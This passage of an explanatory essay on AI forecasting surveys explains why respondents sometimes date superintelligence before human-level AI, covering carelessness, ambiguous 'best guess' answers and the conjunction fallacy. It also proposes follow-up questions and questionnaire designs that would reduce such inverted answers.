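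Carelessness is another possible cause. In a survey of about a hundred questions, some people will swap two answers, type a number of months instead of years, or stop reading. The questionnaire can also contain mistakes. At AGI-09, one question asked experts to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, but some of them saw $1 billion because of a typo.

A careful respondent can also give inverted dates without believing that superintelligence could come first, because a "guess" can mean the most likely year. Here is an invented forecaster who considers five possible futures:

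| Probability | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2030 | 2035 |
| 25% | 2040 | 2045 |
| 15% | 2040 | 2055 |
| 10% | 2050 | 2055 |
| 20% | 2050 | never |

Human-level AI comes first in every row, but its most likely year is 2040, with a probability of 40%, while the most likely year for superintelligence is 2035, with 30%. A forecaster who reports the most likely years will therefore seem to put superintelligence first. The medians are in the usual order, with 2040 for human-level AI and 2045 for superintelligence. Some respondents may not report medians, since AI Impacts noticed that one of the AGI-09 experts seemed to have used "best guess" for something other than the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

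Finally, the respondent's probabilities may be incoherent. If superintelligence entails human-level AI, "superintelligence will exist by 2040" means the same as "human-level AI will exist by 2040, and some of it will be superintelligent". Giving this a higher probability than human-level AI alone is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things together are more probable than one of them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although the first must be true whenever the second is.

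Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, presumably because the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine. A story about an AI that redesigns itself until it far surpasses everyone might likewise seem more probable than the bare statement that human-level AI will exist.

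### Questions that tell the causes apart

A few follow-up questions would usually reveal why someone put superintelligence first:

| Follow-up question | Revealing answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| What could the first superintelligence do, and what couldn't it do yet? | "It could do any research, but it couldn't repair a roof." | A reading that doesn't guarantee the order |
| What do you mean by each term? | "Superintelligence is a program that beats people at chess." | A misunderstood term |
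| Is your date the most likely year, or the year with a 50% chance? | "The most likely year." | A different meaning of "guess" |
| Could superintelligence exist without human-level AI? | "No", but the person keeps both dates as the years with a 50% chance. | Incoherent probabilities |
| You put superintelligence first. Did you mean to? | "No, I mixed them up." | Carelessness |

The question about mixing them up should come last, because people who know their answer looks odd may make up a reason for it or change a date out of embarrassment. A person who changes a date wasn't necessarily careless, since they may have just noticed a mistake in their original reasoning.

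The AGI-09 survey shows that follow-up questions can be worth asking. It put tailored questions to each participant as well as the standard ones. The experts' comments gave an argument for dating Nobel-quality science before the Turing test, an order that might otherwise have looked like a mistake.

The AIMS data could help identify careless respondents without any new interviews. One item told people to choose "Agree" if they had read it. Others asked whether they had heard of various companies and technologies, including invented ones such as "Talos Systems". If people who gave inverted answers claimed to know Talos Systems much more often than everyone else, carelessness would be a likely cause. The survey also asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and one possible answer was that it already is. Someone who thought superintelligence already existed but didn't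 choose this answer either was careless or had an unusual idea of superintelligence.

### How to write better questions

No published experiment seems to have tested ways to prevent inverted answers about AI, so the best evidence comes from research on similar mistakes.

Putting the two definitions side by side makes them easier to compare and would help people who misunderstand the terms. But it probably wouldn't prevent every conjunction error, since most people got the Linda question wrong with both statements in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the first statement was that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Fewer people made the mistake, but 57% still did. Survey designers could similarly ask about "AI that is at least human-level, whether or not it is also superintelligent", which would at least rule out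 the "no higher" reading.

Asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages seems to work better. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. A survey about AI could ask respondents to imagine 100 ways the next twenty years might go, then say how many include human-level AI and how many include superintelligence. Respondents might then see more easily that, if superintelligence entails human-level AI by definition, the second number can't be larger than the first.

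If questions about the interval allowed negative numbers, some respondents would probably get the sign wrong. Letting them choose "before", "at the same time" or "after" and then enter the number of years would be safer. They would also need a way to say that only one of the milestones will ever happen.

A direct question about the order is even more useful, because dates can be misleading even when they are medians and the forecaster is perfectly coherent. Suppose that the definitions don't guarantee the order and that a forecaster sees three possible futures:

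| Probability | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2030 | 2031 |
| 2% | 2060 | 2032 |
| 49% | 2061 | 2070 |

The forecaster's probability of superintelligence reaches 50% in 2032, but their probability of human-level AI does not reach 50% until 2060. Their median for superintelligence is therefore 28 years earlier, although they are 98% sure that human-level AI will come first. If a survey asked only for dates, readers would probably conclude that this person expected superintelligence first. Asking for the probability that superintelligence comes first would prevent this misunderstanding.

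An online form could also check the answers automatically and point out to respondents when they have put superintelligence first. If the definitions allow that order, the form shouldn't reject such answers, because that would force people who expect superintelligence first to report something they don't believe. Even if the definitions rule that order out, as Müller and Bostrom's do, it would be better to ask respondents whether they want to change their answers and to save both the original and the revised ones. Otherwise the check would hide how often people make the mistake.

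To test which of these methods work, researchers could randomly give respondents different versions of the questionnaire, for example one without definitions and one with the definitions side by side, and count the inverted answers in each. If 10% of people put superintelligence first in one version and 5% in the other, the difference would be more than four standard errors with groups of 1,000. With groups of 100, it would be only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.
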